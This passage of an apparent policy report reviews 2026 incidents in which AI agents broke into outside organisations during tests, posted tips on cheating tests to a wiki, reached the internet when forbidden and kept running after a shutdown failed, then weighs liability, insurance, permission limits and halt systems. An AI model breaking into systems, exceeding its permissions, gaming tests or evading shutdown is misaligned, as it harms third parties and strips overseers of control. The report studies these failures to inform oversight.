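Each Claude agent worked alone, so running more of them made an attack more likely but not more severe. The first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran a million such exercises a day would have about 43 break-ins a day. Ordinary work should produce far fewer, because customers rarely ask for a cyberattack and because Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents.

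Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a much higher rate under looser conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the institute allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, with no known harm. Some of the difference in rates arises because AISI counted any unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Even so, rates that differ this much are a poor basis for predicting what agents will do in an office.

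### Incidents that came to light late

Several other incidents became public only because outsiders found them or the developer searched its old records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating in tests, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers then identified at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

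OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised to publish a framework.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about it for months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" the agent was not believed to have seen personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

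The September 20 incident is more worrying in one respect, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A model that was not permitted to use the internet during an information-search test sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). This failure led to OpenAI's second pause. The company noticed the problem much faster than it had in July, but it still couldn't reliably stop a model after detecting a breach.

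### How serious were they?

All of these incidents count as deviation, the lowest of the three degrees on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. None is known to have caused damage near the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control, and none was permanent.

| Incident | Agents involved | Time before the developer noticed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 in the attack | 11 days from the first message in the July tests | Deviation |
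| Claude's three original break-ins, from April 2026 | One at a time, in six runs | About three months for the earliest | Deviation |
| Claude's fourth break-in, January 2026 | One | About seven months | Deviation |
| Medicare website, June 2026 | One | Months | Deviation |
| OpenAI's search test, September 2026 | One | 15 minutes | Deviation |

The wiki posts and the AISI test also belong in the lowest category. The Hugging Face incident comes closest to the next category, because the agents worked together, spread through two companies' systems and continued for days. That incident might already count as loss of control under the wider definition in the European Union's Code of Practice, and so might the two and a half hours in September when the shutdown failed.

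The July incident also fits METR's earlier finding fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment, but the company didn't know what they were doing. The agents carried on while nobody was looking for them, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any of them successfully resisting once the company began stopping the tests. An agent that could hide from an investigation would be a much bigger step towards bounded loss of control than another attack of the same kind.

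OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Christiano feared that people might never get a medium-sized warning before a disaster. This incident may serve as one if developers correct its causes as well as the particular faults these agents found.

### From tests to customers

There is less evidence from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model designed for very long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, added monitoring and then restored limited access. METR's catalogue includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use.

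The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, studied AI products already on the market. It found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. Reports rose 4.9-fold over the six months. But people are more likely to share a transcript when something strange happens, and the use of agents was growing quickly, so these figures can't show how often agents misbehave or whether individual agents are becoming less reliable.

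The tests probably exaggerate how often customers' agents attack other companies, since developers removed safeguards and gave the agents hacking tasks. But they may understate other dangers. An agent that orders a hospital's medicines already has permission to spend money, so it could do harm without escaping from anything. Few hospitals could search millions of transcripts for signs of trouble, as Anthropic did.

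None of the test incidents shows what happens when an institution depends on the agents that fail. OpenAI could stop its July tests without interrupting anyone's medical care or benefit payments. The AWS outage comes closer, because an agent disrupted a working business, but people restored the service within a day. These incidents are evidence that agents fail and, in one case, that large numbers of agents made the failure worse. They provide almost no evidence about whether people would switch off agents they rely on.

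## Rules and limits on deployment

Developers tightened their own safeguards after the incidents of 2026, but they can drop voluntary safeguards more easily than limits imposed by governments, courts or customers. The main proposals for such limits address different parts of Karnofsky's argument.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who pays first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
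| Liability and compulsory insurance | The profit from running risky copies | Developers | Lawsuits against OpenAI pending |
| A shared pace of development | The pressure from rivals | Developers | Under discussion, with no agreement |
| Limits on access and permissions | The roles agents get | Customers | Voluntary guidance |
| A ban on large teams of agents | The number of copies that work together | Developers and researchers | One writer's proposal |
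| Halt systems | The damage done before people regain control | Developers, and customers who keep a fallback | In use for OpenAI's research |

### Making developers pay for harm

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but it can't deter harm beyond what the company is worth, such as the $100 trillion disaster in the earlier example. It also can't deter a catastrophe that would destroy the courts, because nobody could sue afterward.

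Under ordinary negligence rules, victims also have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is hard with frontier models, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means and most of the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had been careful. The company would have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents, but it still couldn't pay more than it is worth.

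Compulsory insurance would add the insurer's money to what the company can pay for harm. Suppose a company worth $20 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of harm on average. The table shows how much of that $50 million the company would save if it were strictly liable and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out.

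| Insurance | Company's average saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| $50 billion of cover, cheaper for careful companies | $35 million |
| $100 billion of cover, cheaper for careful companies | $50 million |
| $100 billion of cover at the same price for everyone | Nothing |

Even partial insurance would make the precaution worth taking if the insurer lowered the premium for companies that took it. If the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, a fully insured company will be less careful than an uninsured one. Insurers set premiums for house fires using data from thousands of past fires, but they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may be unable to cover one.

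Each American nuclear power operator must buy insurance, and after a large accident all operators contribute to a common fund. Each therefore has a financial reason to want the others to be careful, an incentive that is too weak among frontier AI developers when they race. This is only a partial solution, because the law also caps the operators' total liability and the public would bear the rest of a very large loss.

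Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If one in 100 such accidents would become a $100 billion catastrophe, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each accident, and the company would pay before a catastrophe left it unable to. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages. A court could therefore normally add less than $100 million for an accident that cost its victims $10 million.

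The lawsuits of 2026 mostly concern smaller harms than loss of control. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

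The courts will have to decide how far a developer is liable for what its model tells users. OpenAI could pay for harms of this size, so the prospect of damages could deter it from causing them. These cases will probably settle less about liability for agents that harm third parties. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit closer to that problem, connected with the Hugging Face break-in.

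A 2024 EU directive extends the bloc's existing strict liability rules for defective products to software and sets a deadline of December 9, 2026 for member states to change their laws. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis for a claim.

### Slowing down together

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison counts 1,324 names, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

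According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, because no company or country can slow down alone. The statement doesn't ask for a pause. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments don't prepare in advance, they will either be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

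Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would resolve the dilemma only if each developer could verify that the others were complying, which requires a common measure of progress.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a system OpenAI suggested in its November 30 statement, in which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be used alongside other tests to track progress. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. Perplexity would be a poor measure by itself because reinforcement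 learning or better tools can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

A voluntary agreement could collapse as soon as one developer saw a chance to get ahead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore proposes combining joint action by developers with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A regulator could inspect these documents, though OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

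Developers could still run more copies of their models under an agreement to slow training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent a little over a quarter of its computing budget on serving customers. If an agreement left research chips idle, a developer with large bills would have a strong reason to use them to serve paying customers. A company in Anthropic's position could in principle run more than three times as many copies for customers this way. Slower training would therefore limit how capable the copies are and give institutions more time to prepare for them, but it wouldn't limit how much work they do.

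Anthropic has so far declined to slow down alone, and it defended that position in August with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can hold safety talks. Altman has said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements are usually not enough to prove an agreement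 in American courts, and Anthropic's refusal to join OpenAI's August pause suggests that those two companies had no agreement. A signed deal on capability thresholds would be much easier to challenge.

The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*, which it published in November. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace for every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

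### Limiting what one agent can do

Customers can act without waiting for developers to agree. Stix and colleagues recommend that customers first examine an agent's deployment context (its task and surroundings), then its affordances and permissions. The table applies their main steps to the hospital agent that restocks medicines.

| | Question | Answer for the restocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high? | Yes, because patients need the medicines |
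| Deployment context | What else could fail with it? | Suppliers' delivery plans and the hospital's accounts |
| Affordances | Which does it need? | Stock records and the ordering system, but not email or patient records |
| Affordances | What else could it do with them? | Cancel orders, change the delivery address or use an unknown supplier |
| Permissions | What is the least it needs? | To order listed medicines from approved suppliers, up to $500 at a time |
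| Permissions | Is less oversight worth the risk? | For small routine orders, probably |

Suppose the agent places 200 orders a week, 20 of them over $500, and a pharmacist takes ten minutes to check an order. Checking only those 20 takes just over three hours a week, while checking all 200 takes more than 33. At $75 an hour, that is $250 a week instead of $2,500.

The agent could get around the $500 limit by splitting a $2,000 order into five orders of $400. A daily spending cap would prevent this. Neither limit would stop the agent from ordering too little insulin, so the hospital also needs an alarm based on a stock count that doesn't come from the agent. Stix and colleagues add that a more advanced system might manipulate poorly informed staff into giving it more access. The hospital could guard against this by having somebody who never deals with the agent approve any change to its limits.

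Security agencies in five countries recommend a stricter approach in joint guidance announced on May 1 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A literal reading would rule out the restocking agent. The hospital could still let an agent draft orders, or it could have ordinary software reorder insulin whenever fewer than 50 vials remain.

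The agencies illustrate the danger with a fictional purchasing agent. To save time, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it is installed. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

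Several of the agencies' recommendations would make such an attack harder:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in this.
- The agent can't change its own permissions.
- Its passwords expire when the job is finished.
- The organisation starts with narrow access and widens it only as it learns how the agent behaves.

The guidance puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but a company under price pressure will tend to do the opposite. It is also voluntary, even though, according to its introduction, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. A judge might still give it some force by treating it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The law firm Crowell, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), expects compliance requirements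 to grow and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

### Banning large teams of agents

The restocking agent's limits would do little to control thousands of agents working together. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large "swarms" of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on business uses of agents, thinks that people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten at a time and that no person or group could keep track of a much larger number.

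OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem gives a rough idea of what human supervision would involve. With one supervisor for every ten agents, a team of 10,000 agents would need 1,000 supervisors. Paying them $75 an hour for the full 88 hours would cost $6.6 million, about as much as the computing. Each supervisor could feasibly read the required 31 or so agent messages an hour, but not the roughly 1.5 million tokens their agents would also generate in that time. Davenport is therefore probably right that people couldn't follow all the work, though they might notice if agents planned an attack in their messages.

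Davenport doesn't say how a ban would work, and a swarm would be hard to define. A limit on agents that share a task would have outlawed the Navier–Stokes team but not OpenAI's July tests, in which the agents were supposed to work alone. A limit on the number of agents one company runs would outlaw most commercial use. A rule about communication might work better. It could require developers to isolate agents that don't need to exchange messages and to monitor the channels of those that do. Developers would pay for better isolation and monitoring but could keep large teams.

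### Stopping a model that is already at work

If an agent fails despite these limits, people need a way to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system for doing this in the company's research. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job.

Each research job needs authorisation to get output from a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system reports a suspicious job to Control Room, OpenAI's control system, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request. The refusal is delayed because that software stores recent authorisations for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again.

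Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than 35 seconds. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the job if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At 100 tokens a second, an agent generates 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds and 360,000 in an hour. An automatic pause is faster, but it failed in September. Halting the model also doesn't stop programs that agents have already started elsewhere, such as the code they ran on Hugging Face's servers.

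OpenAI can tolerate refusing every request when Control Room fails, because the main effect is to delay research. A hospital that relied on the same rule would lose its agents whenever the safety system broke down. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's customer services. The company says it has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from those.

Shutting down a model makes sense if the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the shutdown. Suppose a fault would cause $10 billion of harm. If a shutdown costs $10 million, managers should order one once they think the chance of a fault is above 0.1%. If customers have come to depend on the model and a shutdown costs $1 billion, that threshold rises to 10%. As dependence grows, even careful managers will therefore keep a suspect model running despite evidence that would once have led them to shut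 it down.

Withdrawing a model is much easier before it is widely deployed. OpenAI had given its model for very long tasks to only a limited group of staff, according to IT Brief New Zealand, so withdrawing it caused little disruption.

Besides keeping a second model ready, institutions can prepare for a shutdown by rehearsing one. If a hospital restocked by hand one day a month, it would lose about 3% of what the agent saves, but it would learn whether its staff could still do the work. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt their agents.

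### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

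The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Claude attacked, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny.

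*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December, though the decision may slip into January. The European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market, and some lawyers argue that the break-ins are exempt because they happened during tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test counts as real-world testing once it reaches a real company's servers, while the AI companies could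 reply that they meant to keep their agents isolated. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model that was already on the market.

If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could run millions of copies of an unreleased model for research with little supervision under the Act. California's Senate Bill 53 may fill part of this gap, because it requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

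Fines alone would be a weak deterrent. The largest possible fine, three percent of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that would be about $390 million, less than 1% of what it planned to spend on compute in 2026. Restricting access to the market would hurt more, since a developer that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose more revenue in a two-month exclusion than it would pay in the largest fine. But the exclusion would hurt European hospitals and companies that relied on its models too, so the Commission may also find this power harder to use as dependence grows.

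### What the limits could cost

Strict limits could deprive people of real benefits. If driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, a rule that kept AI out of all high-stakes work would lead to more road deaths. Requiring human approval would sacrifice much less of the benefit in many office jobs, as in the debugging example, but more where speed matters, so a single approval rule for every job would be a mistake.

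Limits could also help less careful rivals. Willison quotes Amodei's warning about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. A developer that slows down with a rival close behind may lose its influence over how the most capable models are built. The EU's rules partly avoid this problem because they apply to foreign companies that sell models in Europe, but they can't stop a foreign developer from using a model only in its own country.

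The same rules may burden small developers more than large ones. If testing, monitoring and legal work cost $50 million a year, that is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Compulsory insurance would widen the gap, since a new company might be unable to buy $50 billion of cover at any price. An agreement on pace could also make it harder for other developers to catch up with the leaders. The EU reduces the burden on small developers by reserving its strictest duties for models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses one. But as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below that threshold.

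The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Supporters see them as part of a long tradition of building on other people's work, and in July 2026 many supporters signed an open letter defending these models. Anthropic didn't sign but, according to Willison, replied that it had never advocated banning them. A rule that developers must be able to halt every copy would still amount to a ban, because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.
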